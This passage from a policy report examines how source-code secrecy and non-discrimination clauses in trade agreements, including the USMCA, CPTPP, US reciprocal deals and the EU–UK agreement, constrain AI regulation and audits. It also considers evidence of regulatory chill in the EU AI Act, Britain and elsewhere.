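| US–Cambodia | Allowed, if the company may redact trade secrets | Arguable: an interface might count as access to "a particular technology" | Barred: weights are proprietary knowledge, which the exception omits | Barred: only a regulator or court may receive code |

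Small changes to a measure can determine whether it is lawful. An audit based only on documents and test results would not require the code, so it would be lawful under the USMCA and the CPTPP. It might still be unlawful in Cambodia, because internal documents can contain proprietary knowledge. A regulator could also appoint the auditor as its agent and receive the code through the auditor, which might satisfy the USMCA's exception.

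The USMCA entries also apply to US state laws. To challenge an Illinois audit that required a Canadian developer's code, Canada would first have to show that the audit was a condition of selling the model in Illinois rather than a separate duty backed by a penalty.

### Irion and Sanchez-Graells on advance access

Irion would mark more of the measures in the table as barred. Irion thinks laws that require conformity assessments, certification or standard interfaces would be "inconsistent with the protection of software source code inside trade law", mainly because the exceptions in these clauses let courts and regulators act case by case after a problem appears but do not support a general law that applies in advance. The exceptions also let government bodies obtain code but give no access to researchers, journalists and independent auditors, who do much of the work of holding algorithms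 to account.

Irion also believes that the ban covers APIs, because programmers write them in source code. If so, even a requirement to let testers send requests to a model could breach the clause. This is the weakest part of Irion's argument, because testers can use an API without seeing any code. The argument is stronger for laws that dictate how a company must build its interface, if officials would have to read the code to check compliance.

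In *Protecting procurement's AI gatekeeping role in domestic law, and trade agreements?*, a response written soon after Irion's article appeared, the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells accepts much of the analysis but calls the conclusion about conformity assessments "debatable". A less restrictive reading seems possible, particularly where the exception covers disclosure for a regulatory examination. Much would depend on which organizations count as regulatory bodies and how a country's law sets up its advance checks.

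Sanchez-Graells makes this point in a single sentence without working through the text of any agreement, so it is more of an objection than a rival theory. The wording of the USMCA supports it, though. Irion quotes the full list of occasions for access, including "inspection" and "examination", and concludes that the exception works only after the fact, but nothing in the list sets that limit. The word "specific" does support Irion's view that access must be case by case, although a case can begin before a product is on sale.

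The two agreements with India came after this exchange and support Sanchez-Graells. Both include conformity assessment bodies, which ordinarily check products against requirements, and the EU's text allows access as a condition of sale. The agreements can also be used to argue against the less restrictive reading of older agreements, because they show that negotiators can permit advance access explicitly when they want to. That inference is fairly weak, because different governments wrote the newer texts and may have intended only to remove a doubt.

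Irion's argument about private auditors holds up well. Even the agreements with India require some official designation or delegation before an outside organization can receive code. Irion's article received a $5,000 grant from a program that Public Citizen managed, and it drew on a study for a German consumer federation. However, the argument depends on treaty wording that anyone can check.

Sanchez-Graells also points to public purchasing as a way around the dispute, since trade agreements generally leave governments free to ask for code when they buy software. If the exceptions were read strictly, purchasing would become more important as a means of oversight. A health service could refuse to buy any diagnostic system whose code it had not examined. This would help with AI that governments use themselves, but would do little about a lending model that only private banks buy.

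### What only a ruling could settle

A witness told the Canadian Parliament's trade committee that the USMCA's limits on access to code had "not been tested yet", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. No panel appears to have ruled on any of these clauses since. Even if one reading of "specific" fits the text better, a panel might adopt the other, and regulators have to plan for that.

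Some of the open questions also depend on facts. To decide whether code inspection is "necessary" to protect health, a panel would need evidence about the particular system and what testing could reveal about it. Two panels could therefore agree on the law but reach different answers about two products. A ruling would formally bind only the governments in the case, although later panels would probably pay attention to it.

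The parties to an agreement can also clarify an ambiguous clause themselves. ICPA lists an interpretation or side letter on source code and model weights among the changes that could result from the USMCA review. Confirming that "inspection" includes routine checks before release would resolve the critics' main complaint about the exception, while the complaint would be justified if the term were limited to suspected breaches. Either clarification would require the consent of all three governments.

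Cambodia's agreement with the United States does not provide for a panel of arbitrators, so Cambodia cannot count on a ruling. Under Article 7.3, a government that thinks the other has broken a promise may act under its domestic law, after seeking consultations "when practicable". If Cambodia demanded the weights of an American model, the United States could decide for itself that the weights were proprietary knowledge and raise tariffs on Cambodian clothing.

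## How secrecy and non-discrimination clauses have spread

Source-code clauses are still rare in trade agreements, but they are much more common in recent ones. The best count comes from TAPED, the University of Lucerne's dataset of digital rules in trade agreements concluded since 2000. *The Evolution of Digital Trade Law* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler, 2024) reports source-code clauses in 23 of the 432 agreements concluded by November 2023. They appear in 11 of the 383 agreements from before 2020 (about 3%) and 12 of the 49 from 2020 on (about a quarter).

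### How the researchers code a clause

The researchers read each agreement and answer a fixed list of questions about it. One question in *Codebook TAPED* (Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller, 2025) is whether the agreement prohibits governments from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. The coder enters 0 for no, 1 for a soft commitment and 2 for a hard one. A clause saying that a country "shall not" demand code gets a 2, while one saying that it "shall endeavour" not to gets a 1, because other governments could not enforce the promise. Another question is whether the clause mentions algorithms separately, as clauses in at least six agreements did by November 2023.

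Of the 23 source-code clauses, 22 were binding. Many other digital rules are weaker. For example, 107 agreements had a provision on replacing paper trade documents with electronic ones, but only 19 made it binding. Governments seem either to refuse a source-code clause or to accept it as binding.

However, the score does not show how strict a clause is. The codebook has a question about exceptions to data-flow rules, but none about exceptions that give regulators access to source code. The CPTPP, whose clause gives regulators no such access, would therefore get the same 2 as an agreement that lets them inspect code before release. A 2 also doesn't mean that a panel could enforce the clause, because coders record separately whether a country can bring a dispute over the digital rules.

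The total is also imprecise because it includes agreements that never entered into force and some that later agreements replaced. The list of binding clauses since 2020 omits the one in Britain's 2023 agreement with Ukraine, so the true number may be slightly higher. Each agreement counts once, however many countries it includes. The eleven original members of the CPTPP form 55 pairs of countries with the same obligation to each other, while Chile's agreement with Paraguay covers one pair. The count is also three years old. By September 2026 the dataset covered more than 467 agreements, according to its home page, Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller's *TAPED*.

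### Singapore and Britain take over from the United States

The United States led the early rule-making. *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade* (Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei, 2024) reports that more than half of the new digital trade provisions introduced between 2000 and 2019 were in agreements the country was party to. US negotiators led work on three agreements with source-code clauses: the original Trans-Pacific Partnership, the USMCA and a 2019 digital agreement with Japan. The country then largely stepped back, as Congress's grant of negotiating authority lapsed and the Biden administration initially turned away from trade agreements.

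Other governments kept adopting the clauses. Burri and colleagues list 11 binding ones from January 2020 to November 2023, all in agreements that don't include the United States. Britain, which was negotiating for itself after leaving the European Union, is a party to five of these agreements and Singapore to four. One is between the two countries, so together they account for eight of the eleven. The other three are between the EU and New Zealand, Chile and Paraguay, and Moldova and a group of four European countries outside the EU.

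Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei examined whether these later agreements copied the American model or changed it. They compared 12 agreements concluded between 2018 and 2023, sorted the digital provisions into 34 issues, and coded how firmly each provision bound the parties. They conclude that Singapore acted as a "norm entrepreneur", a state that tries to persuade many others to adopt new standards of behavior. Its agreements kept core elements of the American ones and added 14 issues, including digital identities, electronic invoices and the governance of AI. Many of the additions are soft commitments. Jones and colleagues attribute Singapore's effort partly to its wish to become a digital hub, and partly to its interest in keeping digital systems connected while the United States, the EU and China regulated differently.

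*Digital Economy Agreements* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Mesmer, 2025) counts ten treaties devoted to digital trade alone by November 2025. Singapore is a party to six of them, and the article describes it as effectively replacing the United States as the leader in this field. TRIPS was part of a wider package, in which developing countries accepted patent rules partly for the sake of their textile exports. Negotiators of a treaty about digital trade alone cannot exchange concessions on digital rules for gains in other sectors. A government's acceptance of a source-code clause in such a treaty is therefore better evidence that it wanted the rule, or at least did not mind it.

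The clause between Britain and Singapore protects only their own companies, so it does little for OpenAI or Google, and the two governments must have had their own reasons for agreeing to it. This complicates the view that American technology companies write the world's digital trade rules. However, the two governments drew on earlier US-led agreements, which Jones and colleagues describe as targeting measures that large American technology companies saw as obstacles to their business. A company that influenced the Trans-Pacific text in 2015 could have affected what Singapore and Britain signed years later without lobbying either government.

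Some of the later agreements also give regulators more access to source code. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025), a brief from a research institute for Southeast and East Asia, compares the clauses in the region. Singapore's agreements with Australia, Britain and South Korea let authorities obtain code for investigations and enforcement, which the Trans-Pacific text does not. The USMCA already had a similar exception. Singapore's agreement with the EU goes further and allows advance access, for example to check that a product meets legal requirements. That agreement took effect on February 2, 2026, according to LexisNexis (2026).

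Singapore concluded the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement with Chile and New Zealand in 2020. According to Mahusin and Prilliadi, this agreement did most to establish Singapore's model but has no binding source-code clause. The 2025 article by Burri and colleagues lists source code among the subjects that a later protocol opened to dispute settlement, but the provision it cites is about cryptography. That provision stops governments from demanding secret keys and design details of the encryption in a commercial product, but it would not protect the rest of an AI system's code.

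Two regional agreements could extend source-code rules to many more countries. The African Continental Free Trade Area adopted a digital trade protocol in February 2024 with a binding annex on source code. The protocol will take effect once 22 countries ratify it. In October 2025, the ten Southeast Asian countries negotiating a digital agreement announced that they had substantially concluded their talks. Mahusin and Prilliadi recommend that this agreement ban forced disclosure of source code but explicitly let regulators see code before and after a product's release.

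### The World Trade Organization's agreement leaves source code out

The first Trump administration pressed for talks on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization in 2017. By November 2023, 90 members were taking part. A source-code rule in their agreement would have covered far more countries than any bilateral deal. But the United States withdrew its proposal on source code in October 2023, and the July 2024 text contains no binding source-code obligation.

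Negotiators probably dropped the source-code clause mainly because the United States withdrew its support. Australia, Japan and Singapore, which chaired the talks, could also have sponsored it, since all three had signed such clauses elsewhere. But they presumably cared more about a text that many governments could accept, and the participants ranged from the European Union to China and Laos. Once the largest software exporter no longer supported the clause, it would have been easy to drop.

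Opponents were able to block the agreement twice, even without the clause, because adding an optional agreement to the WTO's rulebook requires consensus among all members, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WTO members launch first baseline digital trade rules despite opposition* (2026). On March 28, 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Cameroon, 66 members that account for about 70% of world trade decided to go ahead among themselves. The agreement will take effect once 45 of them have formally accepted it, and will apply only to those that have, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a joint statement on the Australian foreign ministry's website. At a meeting on June 9, the agreement's sponsors discussed bringing it into force by mid-2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force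 by mid-2027*.

In *MC14*, Kanth (2026) reported from the meeting that the United States did not join the agreement. Its subjects include electronic signatures, spam, consumer protection and a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. It also provides for later negotiations on issues it does not address, so a member could propose a source-code clause again. So far, the World Trade Organization has done much less for software secrecy than it did for patents in 1994.

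### Ten agreements in ten months

The United States then returned to source code in bilateral deals. It signed its first two reciprocal trade agreements, with Malaysia and Cambodia, on October 26, 2025, and had concluded ten by August 2026. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) sets out the digital provisions of all ten. CCIA lobbies for such rules and its commentary favors them, but it quotes the articles at length, so readers can check its summaries against the original text.

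All ten agreements have a source-code clause, and the other nine clauses closely follow Cambodia's. They therefore share its problem with model weights, which are probably proprietary knowledge but fall outside the exception for regulatory access. The clauses bind only the partner. In the agreement with Taiwan, the American side affirms that it has no requirements of the kind these clauses prohibit, but it does not promise never to introduce them.

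| Partner | Does the source-code clause exempt government purchasing? | Other notable terms | Time from final notification to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Yes | Must address existing barriers to services that "undermine reciprocity" | 60 days |
| Bangladesh | Yes | Non-discrimination clause covers digital products but not digital services | 60 days |
| Cambodia | Not stated | May not adopt digital competition rules that unreasonably restrict US commerce | None |
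| Ecuador | Yes | May not impose new barriers that restrict US service suppliers | 30 days |
| El Salvador | Not stated | No separate clause on discrimination in services | 5 days |
| Guatemala | Not stated | No separate clause on discrimination in services | 30 days |
| Indonesia | Yes | Each side must seek consultations in good faith, when practicable, before acting on a breach | 90 days |
| Jordan | Not stated | US may end the agreement over some new digital trade deals | 60 days |
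| Malaysia | Yes | May require access to software used in critical infrastructure | 60 days |
| Taiwan | Not stated | US affirms that it has no source-code requirements of its own | 1 day |

CCIA writes that most of the agreements exempt government purchasing from the source-code clause, but only five do so in the articles it quotes. Mahusin and Prilliadi explain that Indonesia requires companies that write custom software for public bodies to hand over the source code or deposit it with a third party. Indonesia's agreement exempts purchasing, so it can keep that rule for American suppliers. The article quoted from Cambodia's agreement has no such exemption, so if Cambodia copied the rule, it would have to argue that a term in a government contract is not a condition of doing business in the country.

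Malaysia kept the most freedom to regulate. Its agreement lets it require access to "software used for critical infrastructure", as far as needed to keep that infrastructure working. "Software" is broader than "source code". If an American AI system helped to run the power grid, Malaysia could argue that the system's weights were part of the software and that officials could examine them. The same agreement would probably prevent Malaysia from demanding the weights of an ordinary chatbot before release.

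Most of the agreements also restrict testing of physical products. The partner must admit American goods that meet US or international standards without requiring further compliance checks. CCIA considers these articles particularly relevant to AI-enabled technologies. Because they cover goods, they would apply to an insulin pump with AI software inside but not to a chatbot that people use online. A health ministry that wanted to test the pump's software before sale might find these articles a bigger obstacle than the source-code clause.

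### A promise not to discriminate

All ten agreements have a non-discrimination clause for digital trade. In most of them, the partner promises to refrain from "measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services" or American products distributed digitally. These clauses could affect laws that source-code clauses do not, such as requirements to publish a safety framework or report incidents.

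None of the clauses that CCIA quotes defines "discriminate". In *The New Containment Doctrine*, Nguyen and Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the vagueness is deliberate because it leaves the United States free to decide what counts as a violation. They think negotiators mainly had in mind laws like the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for the largest platforms. The wording is general enough to cover AI laws too.

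Only Malaysia's clause carries a reservation. Its footnote states that, "for greater certainty", the country "has the right to regulate in the public interest". "For greater certainty" usually introduces a clarification, so the footnote probably confirms a right Malaysia already had rather than creating an exception. It also leaves unclear what happens when a regulation in the public interest discriminates. The footnote would still help Malaysia argue that the parties never meant to prohibit ordinary safety laws. CSIS notes that other countries did not get the footnote and suggests that the United States tightened the language in later negotiations. That may be true for some countries, but Cambodia signed on the same day as Malaysia and did not get the footnote either.

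### Consultations, tariffs and what is in force

Some of the agreements also affect which other digital treaties a partner can sign. Malaysia and Cambodia must consult Washington before entering into certain new digital trade agreements with other countries. Jordan's terms are harsher. Washington can end the whole deal if Jordan signs a digital pact with another country that puts "essential U.S. interests" at risk, a phrase the agreement doesn't define. China has applied to join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, so a country in Jordan's position might hesitate to join an agreement that could later include China. The American agreements could therefore slow the spread of Singapore's model, even though that model grew partly out of American rules.

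Like Cambodia's agreement, the other nine leave enforcement to the governments, and none of the enforcement articles that CCIA quotes provides for arbitrators. Nine of the ten agreements also state that nothing in them prevents further tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade practices or national security. Bangladesh's agreement is the most explicit. If consultations fail, the United States may return some or all of the country's exports to the tariff rate that President Trump set for it in April 2025, so a dispute over an AI law could lead to tariffs on goods such as shirts.

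The Supreme Court has since weakened this threat by striking down the tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency-powers statute, including the April 2025 rates. CSIS points out that the administration can still threaten tariffs under other laws. One is section 301, which the United States used against Brazil and South Korea in the 1980s. It is slower than an emergency order because it requires an investigation first, but the administration's own Trade Representative conducts that investigation.

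It is also uncertain how much of this is binding yet. Each agreement takes effect only after both sides have completed their domestic procedures and notified each other. CSIS, writing after the Supreme Court's decision, found that none of the six agreements it examined (with Argentina, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Malaysia) had entered into force. CCIA's mapping of August 2026 calls all ten binding trade commitments and explains how each enters into force, but does not say which have done so. The ten agreements are therefore better evidence of what these governments were willing to sign than of what they must now do.

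They are also weak evidence of what larger economies would accept. CSIS describes the combined digital markets of the six countries it examined as negligible compared with those of Brazil, South Korea or the European Union. South Korea has made a similar promise about digital services, but only in a non-binding document.

### A safety law with a $500 million threshold

If Malaysia's agreement with the United States were in force, it might affect a Malaysian law that used the $500 million revenue threshold from California's SB 53 and required developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The agreement's non-discrimination clause might matter, but its source-code clause hardly would, because neither duty requires source code.

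Suppose also that 100 developers offer AI models in Malaysia, of which 40 are American, 20 are Malaysian and 40 are from other countries. Ten of them, eight American and two Chinese, have revenue above $500 million. The law never mentions nationality, but it covers no Malaysian companies, and American companies make up 80% of those it covers, compared with 40% of all the developers.

The United States could argue that this is discrimination in effect. World Trade Organization judges have accepted such arguments, including in a case the United States lost to Indonesia in 2012. A US law had banned cigarettes with most added flavors, including clove, but exempted menthol. Most of the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, while most of the menthol ones were American. The judges found that the law treated Indonesian products worse without a good enough reason. The ruling shows how a neutral rule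 can be found discriminatory, though it would not govern a dispute under Malaysia's agreement.

Malaysia's law would be most vulnerable where an exempt local company competed directly with an American one. If both sold similarly capable chatbots to the same banks, the United States would ask why only one had to report incidents. It could also argue that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A small company can build a risky product on someone else's powerful model, while a large American phone maker with a modest model would have to comply because it sells so many phones. A minister's speech promising to spare local startups would also help the American case.

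Malaysia could start its defense with the wording of the agreement. The article on digital services taxes forbids taxes that discriminate "in law or in fact". CCIA explains that this phrase is aimed at taxes that single out large foreign firms, for example through revenue thresholds. The agreement's non-discrimination clause for digital services omits the phrase. Malaysia could reasonably argue that negotiators knew how to prohibit discriminatory effects and chose to do so only for taxes. The United States would reply, also reasonably, that the ordinary meaning of "discriminate" already includes effects.

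It could also count the American developers below the threshold. They are 32 of the 40, so the law exempts 80% of American developers. The two Chinese companies have the same duties as the eight American companies above the threshold, and a Malaysian company would have them too once it grew large enough. On this view, the law distinguishes companies by size, and most large AI companies happen to be American.

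Malaysia would still need to give a reason for the threshold, since the American cigarette law failed for lack of one. It could say that a small company would struggle to afford the paperwork and that large companies' models usually reach more people. This reason would be more convincing if the law also took risk into account, for instance by covering only models trained with a large amount of computing power, as California's does. The footnote on the public interest would support this argument. The California law would also help, because the United States would find it awkward to call a threshold anti-American when an American state uses it. The United States could answer that California's threshold mainly affects companies based in California, so it doesn't favor local firms over foreign ones.

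The same defense would be weaker in Ecuador. Its agreement prohibits "new barriers that restrict U.S. services suppliers" and, unlike most of the others, does not make this depend on how local companies are treated. A law that treated every developer identically could still breach the agreement if the United States persuaded Ecuador that a reporting duty was a barrier.

A panel of arbitrators would have to weigh these arguments and publish its reasons. Under the reciprocal trade agreements, the United States would itself judge the law and choose the response. Malaysia could avoid the charge of discrimination by removing the threshold, but then its 20 local developers, which all have less than $500 million in revenue, would also have to comply.

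## Whether trade commitments have changed regulation

In April 2021, trade officials at the European Commission asked colleagues to narrow the draft EU AI Act to fit a source-code clause in the EU's recent agreement with Britain. The Commission made every change they requested. This is the clearest known case of such a clause changing an AI law. Most of the other evidence concerns digital taxes and rules for large platforms, and much of it involves tariff threats rather than treaty text.

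### The promise to Britain and the draft AI Act

Kristina Irion argues that source-code clauses leave little room for advance checks. Looking for evidence, she asked the European Commission's trade department, in *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs* (2022), for papers from 2017 to 2022 that mentioned source code, algorithms or AI. That request, or a similar one, produced the internal documents that the journalist Luca Bertuzzi described in *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* (2023). The trade policy newsletter Most Favoured Nation quotes his report at length in *Digital Trade Rulez*.

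Under Article 207 of the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has applied since January 2021, neither side may require access to source code owned by the other's companies, whether or not access is a condition of sale. The exceptions cover courts, competition authorities and regulators that enforce laws on "public safety with regard to users online", provided that the regulators protect the code from unauthorized disclosure. The agreement's general exceptions also apply to certification procedures.

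The draft AI Act gave "full" access to source code to market surveillance authorities, the national agencies that check products already on sale, and to notified bodies, the independent auditors that certify some products before sale. In a note dated April 9, 2021, trade officials asked for the word "full" to be deleted in both cases. They also wanted auditors to get code only to assess whether a high-risk system met the law's requirements, and both agencies and auditors to be bound by confidentiality. The Commission published its proposal later that month.

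Access narrowed again before the law's adoption in 2024 as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

| Version | National authorities | Independent auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal draft, before the April 2021 note | "Full" access to source code | "Full" access to source code |
| Published proposal, April 2021 | Source code, if needed to assess conformity and on a reasoned request | Source code, on the same conditions |
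| Final law, 2024 | Source code, on the same conditions and only after testing and document checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient | The trained model and its relevant parameters, after all other reasonable means have been exhausted |

The auditors lost their right to the code but gained access to the model's parameters, which include its weights. For a large language model, that is probably a good exchange. The European Parliament and national governments negotiated these changes after 2021, so the documents from that year cannot show why they were made. Business groups were also pressing for limits. *BSA Voices Concerns Over Source Code Access* (Newman, 2024) reports that the software lobby BSA warned in a position paper that access to source code would endanger trade secrets.

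Some of the 2021 edits fit Article 207 better than others. The confidentiality rule closely follows the article's wording. Deleting "full" helped less, because the article prohibits any required access, including access to only part of the code. Tying access to a conformity assessment probably helped more, because a government that relies on the general exceptions has to show that its demand for access is necessary.

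Most Favoured Nation calls the episode "proof of digital trade rules doing something". Trade officials cited the agreement and got their changes within weeks, which supports this. But the digital policy officials might have narrowed the text anyway, since EU law already protected trade secrets and required them to keep the new powers proportionate. *Written evidence*, submitted by Jones, Collins and colleagues to a House of Lords committee, goes further and says the EU "had to reduce the scope of its regulatory ambitions". No tribunal had required this. The trade department made a legal judgment, and the rest of the Commission accepted it. The written evidence is also not independent confirmation, because it cites Bertuzzi's report and Irion co-wrote it.

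In April 2023 a nongovernmental organization asked the Commission for its trade department's correspondence on the AI Act, and the Commission withheld all or part of four documents. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access* says the Commission argued that disclosure could help the EU's negotiating partners in talks on digital trade, including those at the World Trade Organization. The Commission released more in September 2024, after the act had passed and some of the talks had ended. Its argument does not explain the edits, but it suggests that officials saw a link between the EU's own law and its bargaining position. Presumably, the EU did not want to be seen demanding source code while telling other governments not to.

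Article 207 protects British companies, but the AI Act applies the same access rules to every developer. American companies therefore benefited too, although the EU had made no such commitment to the United States.

The clause has not blocked the Commission's access to the most advanced models. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* that the Commission's draft inspection rules covered code and weights. The final rules also cover both. In a study published in January 2021, three months before the note, Irion predicted that trade law would limit the EU's power to require outside audits. The edits support that prediction, but the limits turned out to be fairly loose. The EU can also test models through their interfaces, which Irion thought a source-code clause would forbid, and no government is known to have challenged that power.

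### Eight months before and after a memorandum

On February 21, 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering officials to examine foreign taxes and regulations affecting American technology companies. *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (Giardini, 2025) looked for the memorandum's effects in the Digital Policy Alert, a database of steps in digital policymaking worldwide. The database had 2,428 entries for the eight months before the memorandum and 2,328 for the eight months after, a fall of about 4%.

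Entries on direct taxes, which include digital services taxes, fell by more than half, and new restrictions on moving data across borders fell by roughly a quarter. Both drops were much larger than the drop in the total. Binding rules and enforcement fell more than guidance did. Giardini describes the effect on AI rules as limited so far and finds it mainly in international deals rather than in domestic law.

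Giardini writes that a "chilling effect" is emerging, but also that the comparison does not establish causality. These statements are in tension, and the second is safer. The periods cover different months of the year, so legislative calendars could explain some of the change. The database may also not yet have included all recent events. Most importantly, the comparison lacks a control group of countries that faced no pressure.

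Suppose tax entries had fallen from 60 to 20 in countries the United States threatened, and from 40 to 30 in the others. The worldwide total would have halved, from 100 to 50. But entries fell by a quarter even without threats, so the threatened countries would probably have dropped to 45 anyway. The threats would then explain only 25 of the total drop of 50. Nobody can do this calculation properly for 2025, because Trump announced tariffs on almost every country that April, leaving few unthreatened countries for comparison.

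Giardini's figures still appear to be the latest. *In the spotlight*, the publications page of the Digital Policy Alert database, lists two related reports from April 2026, but they cover American priorities and the text of the tariff deals.

### Canada's tax and Indonesia's data law

Canada's digital services tax makes it easier to compare the effects of a treaty and a threat, because the United States used them at different times. In August 2024 it requested formal consultations under the USMCA, arguing that the 3% tax discriminated against American companies. Canada kept the tax. In June 2025 Trump threatened to suspend all trade talks, and Canada rescinded the tax within days (Geist, 2026, *Digital Trade Alignment*). The threat worked faster than the treaty, but the dispute never reached a panel, so the episode does not show what Canada would have done if it had lost.

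According to Giardini, India also removed a 6% levy on digital advertising in April 2025, and Pakistan suspended a 5% tax on foreign digital companies that July. These taxes may have been especially easy to give up, because a finance minister can estimate what a tax brings in and compare it with the cost of a tariff. The benefits of an AI safety law are much harder to estimate in money, which could make ministers either more determined to keep it or quicker to drop it.

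Indonesia may be a better test of whether treaty text changes regulation. In its reciprocal trade agreement, it promised to give companies certainty that they can transfer personal data to the United States. Tech Policy Press' *How the United States Used Tariff Deals to Weaken Tech Regulation* reports that this promise conflicts with Indonesia's data protection law, which requires users' explicit consent, and that CCIA had listed the issue among its priorities for USTR. If Indonesia amends the law and cites the agreement, it would be unusually easy to trace the change back to a lobbying request.

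### Britain's delayed AI bill

Labour won Britain's 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It had not passed an AI law by early December 2026. Giardini cites reports that ministers delayed the bill to align with the United States.

Treaty text explains little of this delay. The source-code clauses in Britain's trade agreements protect companies based in places such as the EU, Australia and Singapore. Britain has no such agreement with the United States, so it could demand source code from OpenAI or Anthropic without breaching one. The two governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025 that mentions AI policy frameworks favorable to innovation. But *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the deal's basis as an informal memorandum, and press reports of the delay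 had begun seven months before the signing.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that ministers were also struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. That same month, the government proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems wherever the companies are based, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The proposal suggests that the government was not simply deferring to Washington.

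On December 6, 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC another reason for not passing an AI law. He said it could cut Britain off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). This pressure differs from a tariff because a company can apply it without its government's help. *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that Meta and others had already warned that the EU's approach could cut Europe off from advanced services. Reynolds may have been repeating a company's warning, making an independent judgment or looking for a respectable reason not to act.

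Britain has been firmer about its existing laws. It kept its digital services tax in its 2025 trade deal with the United States. Kirkwood reported in October 2026 that talks on the tax and on online safety rules were still stalled, even though Washington was threatening 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Ministers may find it easier to postpone a bill than to repeal a law in public, although Canada did repeal one.

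### Brazil, South Korea and the EU's platform laws

Brazil's government sent Congress a bill on competition in digital markets in September 2025. It would create a special unit to oversee the largest platforms, most of them American. CSIS reports that the US House Judiciary Committee sent the finance ministry a letter criticizing the bill. Brazil was already under pressure from a section 301 investigation covering digital trade, which USTR had opened in July. The bill still moved forward in March 2026 on an urgency track, which shortens the legislative process, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (2026). Brazil was more cautious about taxes, reportedly holding back a digital services tax bill during trade negotiations before introducing it in July 2025.

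CSIS also counts South Korea among the countries that have resisted American pressure, but the evidence is more mixed. Korean legislators drafted a platform bill narrower than the EU's law, partly to avoid a confrontation with Washington, which objected anyway. The government then promised in its tariff deal that rules on platforms, network fees and data flows would not disadvantage American companies, according to MLex's *South Korea commits to non-discrimination pledge on digital rules*. Giardini adds that USTR reportedly signaled trade investigations if Korea went ahead with digital regulation. Korea's general AI law still took effect in January 2026, although the government postponed fines for at least a year.

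The European Union has held out longest on its two main platform laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. When it signed a framework trade agreement with the United States in August 2025, the Commission insisted that neither law was part of the negotiations. American officials later refused to lower steel and aluminum tariffs unless the EU eased its technology rules. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, replied that "our regulations are democratically adopted", according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules*. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa restrictions on five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped shape the laws, and the other four led nongovernmental organizations working on disinformation and online hate.

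Enforcement may have been less steady than the laws. The EU reportedly delayed fines against Google, Apple and Meta because of trade tensions, but it eventually imposed all three, for a total of €3.65 billion. By April 2026 it was also discussing the Digital Markets Act with Washington, which the US trade representative described as a first. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) reports this and argues for retaliation if the talks fail. ITIF would have had little reason to make that argument in June 2026 if the EU had already given way.

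The size of a country's economy seems to matter in these cases. CSIS argues that tariff threats are less effective when the market is large and voters support the regulation. But there are few cases, and Canada gave up its tax within days even though its economy is far larger than Malaysia's or Cambodia's.

### Why regulatory chill is hard to measure

No tribunal is known to have ruled on a source-code clause. In March 2026, IELP Blog's *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* called conflicts between national digital rules and trade agreements hypothetical, because nobody had litigated one. The lack of cases is weak evidence that the clauses have no effect. Governments seldom bring formal disputes under any trade agreement, and if every regulator held back because of a clause, no case would arise.

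Regulatory chill leaves little evidence because it results in a missing or weaker rule. To detect it, a researcher has to know what a government would otherwise have done. The April 2021 note is valuable because it records the wording before and after trade officials intervened. If the digital policy officials had known Article 207 well, they might have left out "full" from the start, and the documents would not show the treaty's influence even though it had been most effective.

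Officials can also exaggerate the effect of trade commitments. An official who dislikes a proposal may cite a trade agreement because a legal objection sounds more neutral than a political one. Similarly, a minister who never wanted an AI bill can blame US tariffs for its delay.

Dates and treaty membership rule out some explanations. Trump's threats over digital rules cannot have caused the 2021 edits, which came years earlier. A source-code clause with the United States cannot have caused Britain's delay, because no such clause exists. Likewise, the pressure on Brazil came from an American investigation rather than a commitment in a trade agreement.

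The causes of the EU AI Act's delay are much harder to identify. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Technology companies had lobbied for a delay, and the United States was attacking European regulation at the same time. The Commission pointed to practical problems, such as member states being slow to appoint the authorities and auditors that would apply the law. It had also decided to simplify European regulation more generally. All of these could have contributed, and a count of delayed laws would not distinguish between them.

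A more convincing study would compare similar countries with and without a source-code clause and follow their AI bills from the first draft. It would need to start before the clause took effect, since governments that already prefer light regulation may be more willing to agree to one. It would also need access to early drafts, which most governments do not publish.

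## Campaigns that blocked or reversed rules business had won

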